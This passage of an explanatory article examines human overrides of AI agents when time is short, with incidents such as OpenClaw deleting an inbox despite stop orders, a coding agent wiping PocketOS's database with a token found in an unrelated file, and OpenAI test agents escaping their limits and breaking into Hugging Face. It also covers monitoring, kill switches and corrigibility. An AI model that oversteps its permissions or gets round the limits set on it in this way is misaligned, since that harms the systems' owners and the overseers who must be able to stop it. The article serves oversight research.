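# Human Override of AI Agents When There Is Little Time to Intervene

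## What counts as a human override

An AI agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal with some independence from the person who set it. A program that reads a mailbox, decides which messages are junk and deletes them is an agent, but a chatbot that answers a question about email is not. Agents now write and run code, shop and answer customers, often faster than the people they work for can follow. A human override is a way for a person to stop, change or replace what an agent is doing, whatever the agent would otherwise do. People disagree about whether every agent should have an override, and about how useful one is when a person has only seconds to use it.

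Definitions of "agent" vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used products and set four tests for inclusion instead of choosing among the definitions. A product had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal through several steps, be able to change things as well as talk about them, and handle varied tasks. The last test excludes a car that can only park itself. Overriding such a car raises much the same problem, so a wider definition is more useful here. Agents also differ in how independent they are, and whoever sets an agent up decides much of its independence. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, points out that the same model on the same task can fail differently depending on how much it does between points of human involvement.

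The most important words in the definition of an override are "whatever the agent would otherwise do." If the supervisor, the person whose job is to use the override, can halt the agent only when it cooperates, the supervisor has a useful way to make requests but not an override.

### Five forms

Overrides differ mainly in when they happen. Approval comes before the action. For example, an email assistant drafts a reply, which stays in the drafts folder until the user presses "send". Not responding is safe because the email isn't sent without approval. This works only if the agent can't give the approval itself. Wang and colleagues describe a case from December 2025 in which Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, inherited an engineer's elevated permissions and so bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems.

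A stop interrupts an agent while it is working, as when a user sees a coding assistant rewriting the wrong folder and clicks the stop button. The agent carries on unless somebody stops it.

In a takeover, the human does the task in the agent's place. For example, when a shopping agent reaches the payment page, the user might complete the purchase by hand. This is the most demanding kind of override for the supervisor, who has to be able to do the task and work out how much of it the agent has already done.

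Redirection changes what the agent is working on without stopping it. The documentation page *Steer* for OpenClaw, an open-source agent discussed below, gives the example of a user telling a coding run to "prefer the smaller patch and keep the tests focused". *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), which introduced a test of how web-browsing agents handle interruptions, sorts such messages into additions, revisions and retractions. A redirection is an override in the full sense if it changes a limit that the surrounding program enforces, while a note typed to the model is a request. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of a driver who, for one manoeuvre only, makes a self-parking car turn farther from a tree.

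An undo happens after the agent has acted, as when the user restores a deleted file from the recycle bin. It still counts as an override because it replaces the agent's result with the person's decision. It works only if the action left behind what is needed to reverse it. In another of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, Google's coding agent Antigravity set out to clear one project's cache but deleted a whole drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts at recovery largely failed.

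Herrmann's term, "intervenability", is narrower than override. He excludes the emergency stop because, in his view, a proper intervention is temporary and lets the system resume.

### The OpenClaw email case

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own computers, connect to their email and calendar, and can instruct through a messaging app. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had it running on a Mac mini. After it had sorted a small test inbox for weeks without trouble, she pointed it at her real one. According to her post, reproduced in Willison (2026), she told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to".

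The agent started deleting emails. Yue's screenshot of the conversation shows that she asked what was going on at 6:00 pm, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Commands kept running throughout, including one with the comment "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". Yue finally ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there. Her post about it drew close to 10 million views, according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026).

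Approval was the first of two separate things that failed. A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, the software condenses the earlier material, a step known as compaction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* likens the result to a photograph that loses detail each time it is compressed. According to Yue, the large inbox triggered compaction, and her instruction was lost in the process. The approval requirement had been a sentence in the conversation, and once it was gone, nothing else prevented the agent from running the delete command.

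OpenClaw's code suggests that the stop failed because of how the program matched messages, rather than because the agent read three orders and ignored them. The program did have a stop that bypassed the model. It compared each incoming message with a short list and aborted the run if the whole message matched an entry. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change made after the incident, contains the old list: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The command "/stop" also worked. So "stop" on its own should have ended the run, but "STOP OPENCLAW" could not. None of Yue's messages matched, so the program treated them all as ordinary conversation.

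An order sent as an ordinary message can reach the model late. OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes a default under which a message that arrives in the middle of a run reaches the model only after its latest commands have finished. Around the turn of the year, the default held such messages until the whole run was over. If Yue's installation still worked that way, the model may not have received her orders while it was deleting. Even under the newer default, one command can do a lot of damage before the model reads a new message; another comment in the screenshot reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

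OpenClaw's developers reacted quickly. The test version numbered 24 February added "stop openclaw", "do not do that" and a number of other phrases, allowed for exclamation marks, and included several more languages (OpenClaw, 2026). These changes would have caught Yue's messages. But the program still looks for exact phrases, and "stop deleting my email" is not among those listed in OpenClaw's *FAQ*. The same FAQ advises users to ask the agent to kill any background process it has started.

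Accounts of the damage differ. Wang and colleagues report that more than 200 emails were "irreversibly deleted", while the heading of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. The visible commands use the word "trash", and people can usually recover mail from a trash folder for some weeks, so the permanent loss may have been small. Nearly everything public about the case can be traced to Yue's own posts.

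### Asking an agent to stop and making it stop

Killing the processes stopped the agent, but Yue's messages were only requests. For a request to work, the model must receive it, take it into account, and give it more weight than everything else in its context, including the task. Wang and colleagues describe a prohibition typed into a prompt as "a request the agent weighs against others". They also found that users who regained control generally did so from outside the channel they had been using to give orders.

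A stop needs to work outside the agent's reasoning because whatever went wrong there can also undermine the correction. Compaction that removed one instruction can remove the next, and a model that has misread its task may also misread an objection to it. An inbox can also contain emails written to manipulate the agent, which the model receives as text alongside the owner's orders. A reliable stop therefore acts on something the agent needs, such as the process it runs in or its access to the mail account. Revoking that access would probably have stopped the agent without Yue having to run to her computer.

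Asking an agent to stop is still useful, because an agent that receives the request in time can finish the file it is writing and report where it left off, whereas a killed process may leave a job half done. It is sensible to have both options and force a stop only if the request goes unanswered.

### Monitoring, kill switches and corrigibility

Monitoring lets a person see what an agent does, but does not by itself let them intervene. Between 6:00 and 6:03, Yue could read the commands as they ran but could not affect any of them. Staufer and colleagues record monitoring and emergency stops as separate features of a product, which seems right. Herrmann calls the powers of review and intervention inseparable, and in practice each is of little use alone, since a supervisor who has a stop button but cannot see the work cannot know when to press it.

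A kill switch is an override that shuts down a whole system. It is the bluntest kind of stop, and Yue improvised one when she killed every process. Slowing or pausing the agent is milder, and a staged override arranges such measures in order of increasing force.

Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction from outside. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) cites 2015 work by Soares and colleagues for the idea. An override is part of the setup around the agent, and either can exist without the other. A corrigible agent with no off switch still stops when it receives a request to, and cutting the power stops an agent that isn't corrigible, unless it has found a way to prevent that.

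*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* uses the name "external kill switch" for text meant to make an agent halt, placed in web pages or other material the agent reads. The text works only by bringing about corrigible behaviour, so despite its name it is a way of asking the agent to stop rather than forcing it to. Someone defending a website against a stranger's agent may have no other option.

Yue's case is weak evidence for or against corrigibility. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that when she confronted the agent afterwards, it admitted the violation, apologised and wrote her rule into its permanent memory. An agent that responds like that might well have stopped if it had read the messages in time.

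### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, an agent cannot act until a person decides. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in while it works. Staufer and colleagues borrow a finer scale for the user's role, which runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer.

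People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Herrmann, drawing on European Union guidelines, takes "human in the loop" to mean that people can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. That might also describe a person on the loop with a fast enough stop button. He says the guidelines also accept that intervening in every cycle may be neither possible nor desirable.

The labels describe what a person can do, which may differ from what the person intended. Yue set herself up in the loop and changed no settings afterward. When the instruction vanished, she was on the loop at best. Once her messages had no effect, she was out of the loop until she reached the Mac mini.

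### Three readings of "always"

"Agents should always include an override" can mean that someone must be able to stop the agent eventually. Yue's setup met that standard, since she did end the process. The statement can also mean that someone must be able to stop any action before it takes effect. The setup failed that standard for every email the agent trashed while she was trying to stop it. A third meaning is that a human must decide every action, which Yue had asked for in writing but did not get.

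These demands differ greatly in strength, and an argument for one may not support another. Being able to switch off a malfunctioning agent is a modest requirement, and the reasons for it give little support to a rule that a person must approve each step. Similarly, the fact that nobody can sensibly approve thousands of actions an hour is a fair objection to that rule, but not to an off switch. Herrmann argues that if users had to intervene routinely, it would be better to replace or reconfigure the system. This is a reason against requiring a human decision on every action, but not against letting a person eventually stop the agent. Much of the disagreement about override comes from confusing these demands, with one side defending the off switch while the other attacks universal approval.

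Limited time most affects the requirement that someone can stop any action before it takes effect. An agent can meet this requirement only if the supervisor's command takes effect before the point of no return, after which stopping the agent no longer prevents the harm.

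## Intervention windows and how to measure them

The intervention window is the time between the first sign of trouble that anyone could have detected and the point of no return. Response time starts at the same sign and ends when the supervisor's command has taken effect. An override can prevent a harm only if the response time is shorter than the window. For example, if a delivery robot turns towards a staircase four seconds before it would fall, a supervisor who needs five seconds to stop it will be too late.

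Both clocks start when a sign becomes detectable, even if nobody detects it until much later. If they started when somebody noticed the sign, a company with no monitoring could claim an excellent response time, because its clock would start only when a customer complained. The drawback of starting earlier is that signs look clearer in hindsight, and people can disagree about which one came first. Anyone who reports the length of a window should therefore say which sign they counted from.

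The point of no return depends on the harm. When OpenClaw was clearing Summer Yue's inbox, each email had its own point of no return, so stopping halfway would have saved the rest. A single command that deletes a whole database puts all the data at risk at once. Some failures leave no window for intervention. Wang and colleagues cite an Apple Intelligence notification that announced the winner of a darts championship before the final had taken place. Users could see the mistake only after it appeared on their phones.

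### The parts of response time

Suppose an agent starts deleting customer records in the middle of the night. Monitoring software has to distinguish the deletions from the agent's ordinary work (detection) and send the supervisor a message (alert). The supervisor has to wake up and look at the phone (noticing), work out what the agent is doing and whether it is supposed to (understanding), and decide whether to stop it (deciding). Then the supervisor has to log in and press the right button (commanding), and the system has to carry out the command (taking effect).

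These times add up, so speeding up a short step saves little time overall. A stop button that works in a tenth of a second instead of a full second makes no practical difference if the supervisor takes ten minutes to look at the phone. An automatic stop can save far more time because it skips the steps between detection and the stop taking effect.

### Why averages mislead

The intervention window *W* and the supervisor's response time *R* both vary. An agent might take nine seconds to do serious damage on one day and an hour on another, and its supervisor might be watching the screen or away at lunch. The important quantity is therefore P(*R* < *W*), the probability that the response time is shorter than the window.

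Comparing the average intervention window with the average response time can be misleading. Suppose half of an agent's failures leave a window of 10 seconds and half leave 120 seconds, and the supervisor takes 5, 30 or 60 seconds to respond, each a third of the time. She prevents only a third of the harms with short windows but all of the others, so the overall probability of prevention is (1/3 + 1)/2, or two thirds. A third of the harms still happen, even though the average window is 65 seconds and the average response takes about 32.

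That calculation assumes that response time is independent of the length of the window. If the slowest responses fell on the shortest windows, the probability in the example would drop to one half. This could easily happen if, for instance, a company avoids disturbing customers by running its agent's riskiest jobs at night, when the supervisor is asleep.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live database its customers relied on. The founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials.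 It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions. Railway did not require confirmation, and a single command deleted the volume, which held both the database and its backups. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

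To estimate whether a supervisor could have stopped it, the table adds up the steps for someone already watching the agent's commands and for someone who gets an alert on a phone. All the figures are illustrative guesses.

| Part of response time | Watching the screen (seconds) | Alerted by phone (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 | 1 |
| Alert | 0 | 2 |
| Noticing | 1 | 20 |
| Understanding | 3 | 30 |
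| Deciding | 1 | 5 |
| Commanding | 1 | 10 |
| Taking effect | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Total** | **7** | **69** |

With these numbers, the person with the phone is a minute too late, while the person at the screen has two seconds to spare. But three seconds is an optimistic estimate for understanding the command, which identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. A supervisor would have had to know that the string meant the production database. The agent wrote afterwards, at Crane's request, that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If understanding took six seconds instead of three, the total would be ten seconds and the supervisor would be too late.

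Few people watch a coding agent all the time. If a supervisor watches a tenth of the time, intervenes within the nine-second window in half of the cases they see, and never intervenes in time when not watching, the probability of preventing the harm is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%.

Even that may be too optimistic, because if the window started with the delete command, it lasted at most nine seconds. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that a deletion requested through Railway's API ran immediately and could not be undone. Killing the agent on PocketOS's computer after the request reached Railway probably would not have stopped the deletion, so a supervisor trying to prevent it by stopping the agent would have had to act before the agent sent the command.

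An earlier sign was the agent's search for a token in files unrelated to its task. The window was longer than nine seconds if counted from that search, though Crane doesn't say by how much. But such an early sign is ambiguous. Coding agents read files constantly, and a supervisor would soon learn to ignore an alarm that went off at every unexpected read. The delete command is a much clearer signal, but waiting for it would leave almost no time to act.

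Crane contacted Railway's chief executive publicly within ten minutes, which is quick for a person but more than sixty times as long as the nine seconds. Railway (2026) describes a change that lets users undo deletions made through its programming interface for 48 hours, as they already could for deletions made through its website. The change delays the point of no return without slowing the agent, so the same response would now be early enough.

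The point of no return for the data was later than anyone at PocketOS knew. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible, and PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup. But Railway kept separate disaster backups and eventually recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware also reported. The recovery came too late to undo the outage for the rental companies, whose customers turned up on Saturday morning to collect cars but had no booking on record. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its AI incident collection, lists a 30-hour outage as well as data loss.

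### What 695 incidents can and cannot show

PocketOS is one of the examples in the study by Wang and colleagues, who looked for patterns across 695 incidents. They drew these from the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, two public collections of reports about AI causing harm or controversy, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. Searches by product name, tag and title produced 950 candidates, not counting duplicates. The researchers excluded 255 that involved no real agent, no actual failure, or no failure in the interaction between the agent and people.

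The researchers checked a random sample of 280 records that the searches had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the study is missing more than 200 relevant incidents from the two collections. None of the 23 needed a new category, which suggests that the list of categories is fairly complete.

Two of the researchers sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could belong to several. They also coded each agent's autonomy as low if the user was involved in each thing the agent contributed, and high if the agent carried on by itself between points of user involvement. To test the coding, both researchers independently classified the same 139 incidents. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the kinds of failure, so the categories seem reasonably clear.

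The category closest to a missed window is "no timely intervention", in which people could see the failure but had no meaningful chance to stop the action before it took effect. It contains 60 of the 695 incidents, and 54 of those 60 involved high autonomy. There were 242 high-autonomy incidents in total, so the category covers about 22% of them and 1% of the other incidents.

These counts do not show that autonomous agents are about twenty times as likely to leave people no time to intervene. Wang and colleagues warn against this kind of inference. Their counts cover only the incidents that journalists and others chose to report, so they don't measure how common each failure is among all the agents in use. The collections may overrepresent severe cases, consumer products and English-language stories. The high-autonomy incidents also come mostly from the later part of a ten-year period, so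 the comparison is partly between newer and older systems.

Successful overrides also rarely leave a public record. If a supervisor stops an agent with a second to spare, there is usually no harm to report and no incident to add to a collection. The study therefore can't be used to estimate P(*R* < *W*), because it contains many of the failures and few of the successes. It also defines high autonomy as the agent working by itself for a while, which makes late discovery more likely, so some of the difference comes from the categories themselves. The finding is still consistent with the mechanism, in which an agent that does more between human checks has more opportunity to finish something harmful.

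Two other categories concern different parts of response time. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. In 42, somebody tried to stop the agent or hand the task to a human, but the attempt didn't restore control. The incident with Yue's inbox is one of these. Most incidents in both categories involved low autonomy, so supervisors can miss errors and lose control even when agents do little by themselves.

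The collections don't record how many actions an agent took between the last human input and the harm, or whether it had to stop and ask for approval along the way, so it is hard to work out the length of an intervention window from them. In one case, someone used a routine-looking request to get a financial company's agent to export 45,000 customer records. The company's log recorded the export only after the data had left, which can help investigators but is too late for a supervisor to stop the export.

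### OpenAI and Hugging Face: two weeks were not enough

In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to find and exploit security weaknesses and had not told them to attack any outside organization. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

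| Date in 2026 | Alert, decision or stop |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents breaking the limits on their behaviour |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test run need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes the affected service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
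| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and blocks the test from running |

The window to intervene before the break-in was two weeks, measured from the alert on 27 June. OpenAI began its first lasting stop 22 days after the alert, eight days after the break-in. This window was long enough for several committee meetings, whereas at PocketOS a person would have had to react almost instantly.

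The June alert reached responders, who investigated it, traced it to the test and decided to let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to that decision. The responders had gone through most parts of response time, from detection to decision, but a faster stop button would have made no difference because they chose not to stop the test.

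It would be unfair to judge that decision only by what happened later. People on call see many alerts, and stopping a test for each one would make testing nearly impossible. A fair judgement would also consider how many similar alerts they had been right to dismiss. They also seem to have lacked useful information from an internal team, which had seen some of the same behaviour in late May. According to OpenAI, the significance of that behaviour was not apparent to the leaders who handled the response on 5 July. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

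Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in by itself, because a stop protects people only while it lasts. OpenAI did intervene on 5 July, when it took the affected service offline. The responders fixed the weaknesses they knew about and let testing resume on 7 July, before OpenAI understood the wider problem. By the next day, agents had again got around the limits.

So there is another reasonable way to count. If the intervention of 5 July ended one episode and a new one began on 8 July, the second window lasted about three days, and OpenAI's next alert came eight days after that window closed. On this count the main failure was late detection, while counting from June makes the decision to continue look more important. Both problems were real, and fixing only one might not have been enough.

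On 19 July the response was quicker, but the first stops still came five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. OpenAI's timeline lists several further actions by the agents during that time. We don't know how much of the interval was spent noticing, understanding or deciding. The alert came shortly after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, which may have slowed the response. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also fell on a weekend.

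Stopping everything took even longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of unreleased models behind most of the activity. It then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July. A command that takes effect in one place may leave copies of the agent working elsewhere, so it should count as having taken effect only when the last relevant copy has stopped.

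SiliconANGLE reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intruder that had spread through several of its internal systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

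Hugging Face's account also shows how long it can take to understand an incident. The company used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. The first models it tried refused because their safeguards did not distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone carrying one out, so it had to switch to a model running on its own computers. Hugging Face recommends having such a model ready before an incident, which seems like an easy way to save time.

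### Fast agents and slow responses

The PocketOS deletion and the Hugging Face intrusion both involved agents that worked faster than people, but the agent's speed made the intervention window short only at PocketOS. At Hugging Face, the agents took thousands of quick actions, and a supervisor could not have judged each one in time. But the harm took days to build up, so a supervisor could have ended the process without catching every action. An agent's speed is therefore a poor guide to the length of the window unless we also know how much harm a single action can do.

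One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the harm would have happened even if a competent supervisor had been watching and had stopped the agent at the first clear sign of trouble. If it probably would have, the window was too short for a person, and better training or a louder alarm won't help much. The company has to let the agent do less without approval, use an automatic stop, or move the point of no return later, for example by delaying actions or making them reversible.

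If the supervisor would have succeeded, the delay arose elsewhere and the company needs to find out where. If detection was late, it needs better monitoring and someone awake to receive the alerts. If people saw the alert and decided to carry on, it needs clearer rules about what should lead to a stop and who may order one. OpenAI plans to define severity levels that trigger escalation and to clarify who can pause or end an activity. These are sensible responses to the events of 27 June, but they would not have helped PocketOS, where the deletion finished before anyone could have consulted a rule.

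A rule with a low threshold for stopping would have caught the problem in June, but it would also interrupt a lot of harmless work, and staff under pressure to finish might start looking for ways around it. OpenAI also calls for safeguards that work as fast as the agents. These would help when people are too slow, but somebody still has to decide in advance what the safeguards should stop.

Yue's case was also different, because most of the time was spent getting a command to take effect. More supervisors would only have sent more messages that didn't stop the agent.

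### Measuring a real system

To measure how long each part of a response takes, a company should log when the first sign of a problem appeared, when the alert went out, when the supervisor opened it, when the supervisor gave the override command, and when the agent took its last action. The time between opening the alert and giving the command includes both understanding the problem and deciding what to do, which are hard to separate without asking the supervisor.

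Real emergencies are rare, so the company will also need drills. It can have an agent do something harmless that looks like trouble, at a time the supervisor doesn't expect, and measure how long the agent keeps going. The company will learn more about the worst cases from a drill at three in the morning than from one on a weekday afternoon. It should also measure the other side of the inequality by trying to restore a deleted file or database. PocketOS, for example, didn't learn where its backups were stored until it had lost them.

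Average response times from these records can be misleading, because alerts that never lead to a stop have no response time to include. If OpenAI counted only completed stops, its average would leave out the alert of 27 June and make its performance look better than it was. A company should instead report how often a stop took effect within a given time, and count every dangerous case in which nobody stopped the agent as a failure.

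## How well people intervene when they have little time

Much of the research on how quickly people can step in comes from driving simulators. In a typical experiment, a car drives itself for several minutes while the participant reads or watches a video. Then the car meets something it can't handle, such as a broken-down vehicle in its lane, and sounds an alarm, which researchers call a takeover request. The time budget is how long the participant has before the car reaches the obstacle, and the takeover time is how long the participant takes to start steering or braking.

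Takeover time is usually measured from the alarm, so unlike response time, it excludes the time the car took to detect the problem. Late detection can leave the driver no time to intervene. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two real cars drifted out of their lanes. One car warned its driver an average of 0.56 seconds beforehand and the other 0.47 seconds, which is too little time for almost anyone to take over.

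### How long drivers take

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and concluded that no single takeover time fits all situations. The usual reference point is an average of 2.72 seconds, from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, in which Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Those studies reported 520 averages for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

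The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry. People with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they take over, so a slow response is not always a bad one. Zhang and colleagues mention several studies in which drivers under pressure reacted quickly but braked or steered too hard, which can be dangerous.

Circumstances can change takeover time by a second or more. In experiments that compared two conditions directly, holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to an alarm they could hear than to one they could only see, though few studies tested this. They were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Most of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, so the overall average may be too low for someone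 caught by surprise for the first time.

Drivers of real cars have been faster still. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. These were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly somebody reading a magazine would respond.

The slowest drivers matter most for safety, but an average doesn't show how slow they are. A few people take much longer than the rest, and some never react at all. The averages in these studies leave such people out. A company would leave them out too if it counted only the alerts that led someone to stop the agent. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis can't show how much time is safe.

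### Hands on the wheel and eyes on the road

Reaching the controls takes less time than understanding the situation. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, put 89 drivers in a simulator and grouped them by how they divided their gaze between the road and another task. A vehicle ahead then swerved to reveal a broken-down car, leaving 4.9 to 6.6 seconds before a collision. Drivers who had monitored the road poorly reacted later and more often did the wrong thing. They were ready to steer or brake as quickly as the others, so the delay seems to have come from working out what was happening.

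The same researchers tested this idea with 79 drivers in *Is take-over time all that matters?* (2016). Most wrote an email, read a news article or watched a video while the car drove at 120 km/h, and a control group of 11 had no other task. In one situation, the lane markings faded in a bend and the drivers had four seconds before the automation switched off. When it did, a gust of wind pushed the car left for ten seconds.

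All the groups put their hands on the wheel about equally fast, in roughly a second and a half. However, the people who had been reading or watching a video then strayed an average of 28 or 29 centimetres from the centre of the lane, compared with 20 in the control group. An extra eight or nine centimetres will rarely cause an accident on a motorway, but this was a mild situation with an easy correction, and a harder one might have produced a larger difference.

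This study's evidence that distracted drivers took over just as fast is weaker than it sounds. More than a third of all the drivers did nothing to switch off the automation within the four seconds, including over half of those watching a video. Among drivers who acted in time, the video watchers took 3.02 seconds and the control group took 1.86, though the groups compared were all very small. A safer summary is that distraction did not slow drivers' hand movements but may have slowed their decisions.

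Drivers also misjudged how distracted they were. They rated writing an email as the most distracting of the three tasks and watching a video as the least, yet the video watchers did worse on several measures. If supervisors misjudge their own distraction in the same way, asking them whether they are paying attention won't reveal much.

Later in the drive, the car slowed down well before its lane ended at some roadworks. In the control group, 36% of people took over before any alarm sounded, compared with between 0% and 11% in the distracted groups. People who were watching acted on an earlier sign of trouble, which gave them more time to intervene.

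The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reports a larger British experiment, with 97 people in two simulators. The researchers told participants to take over when they felt ready and safe, and gave them up to 30 seconds. Some needed more than ten seconds, the limit under the rules for automated lane keeping. Participants who were using a phone often took over quickly but kept using it while driving. Almost no one in the experiment checked the mirrors.

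The table compares typical times. The first two rows come from earlier studies that Zeeb and colleagues cite, the third from Zhang and colleagues, and the last from research summarised by the Department for Transport.

| What the driver has done | Seconds after the alarm |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 0.7–1 |
| Put hands on the wheel | 1.2–1.8 |
| Started to steer or brake | 2.7 on average |
| Understood the traffic situation | 3–20 |

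A driver taking over may well act before understanding the situation. A 2021 review by TRL, a British transport research organisation, describes a similar pattern in which drivers first respond fairly quickly and then need time to recalibrate. More awareness beforehand may not be enough to prevent this. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) cites studies in which drivers who knew more about their surroundings did not drive better after taking over. Their mental load seemed to matter more.

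Liang and colleagues compared the time budgets that ten studies recommended for drivers taking over from a car with the takeover times those studies measured. Drivers took 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended budgets left them another 6 seconds. The 6-second figure is only a rough guide because it partly reflects which budgets the researchers chose to test. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. But the figure does suggest that drivers need more time than their first reaction takes.

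Liang and colleagues found that results improve as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time, but get worse again as it grows further. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

People sometimes fail to override automation even when the control is within easy reach. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes an experiment with 32 drivers whose car braked for no reason. They could override the braking by pressing the accelerator, but 25 failed to, although the researchers had given half the drivers the kind of explanation found in car manuals. Pressing the accelerator while the car is braking in an apparent emergency goes against most people's instincts. In another part of the experiment, the automation reached its limits in a bend and all 32 drivers ended up in the oncoming lane.

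### The Boeing 737 MAX

The simulator studies measured how people respond, whereas Boeing's safety case for the 737 MAX included an assumption about how pilots would respond. The aircraft had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. MCAS did this by moving the stabilizer, an adjustable surface on the tail. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later. A separate pair of cutout switches disconnected the stabilizer's motor from the automatic commands, so pilots could override MCAS whatever the software commanded.

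In assessing the risk of MCAS acting when it shouldn't, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and act on it immediately, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed this assumption. Partly because of it, Boeing classed the failure as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and brings weaker safety requirements.

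Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but it simulated only the stabilizer's movement and not the faulty sensor that might cause it. The pilots therefore had one clear problem to solve. On the real flights, the bad sensor data also made the captain's control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. After the first automatic movements, MCAS, an automated flight-control system, pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered every push, though they only partly countered the last few. Judged only by how fast they reacted to each movement, they would look like good supervisors, but each correction left MCAS able to push the nose down again. The crew had minutes to intervene but did not diagnose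 the problem.

A different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. After the stabilizer had moved automatically several times, the captain used the cutout switches to turn off its motor. He then switched the motor back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and cut it off for good. The crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight. The override could work, and the captain had time to test his guess about what was wrong.

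Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its crew also appear to have used the cutout switches, after two automatic movements. By then the FAA had issued instructions to use the switches and leave them off. But MCAS had left the aircraft out of balance, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. The recorded data suggest that the motor was reconnected about 32 seconds before impact. MCAS soon pushed the nose down again.

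This crew found the right override, but stopping the system did not undo what it had already done. Similarly, someone who successfully stops a software agent halfway through moving a company's files may be left with only some of the files moved and not know how to fix the problem.

Three flights are too few to estimate how often pilots would succeed, and the accidents had other causes besides the crews' response time. The NTSB stressed that its report did not analyse the pilots' actions. It criticised the gap between what Boeing had assumed and what the crews experienced, and recommended that manufacturers account for all the alerts a pilot might face at once. Companies that hold drills for agent failures could easily repeat Boeing's mistake by testing supervisors with one clear alert at a quiet time, which is much easier to handle than the same alert arriving with forty others and a phone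 call from an angry customer.

### Approving what a software agent does

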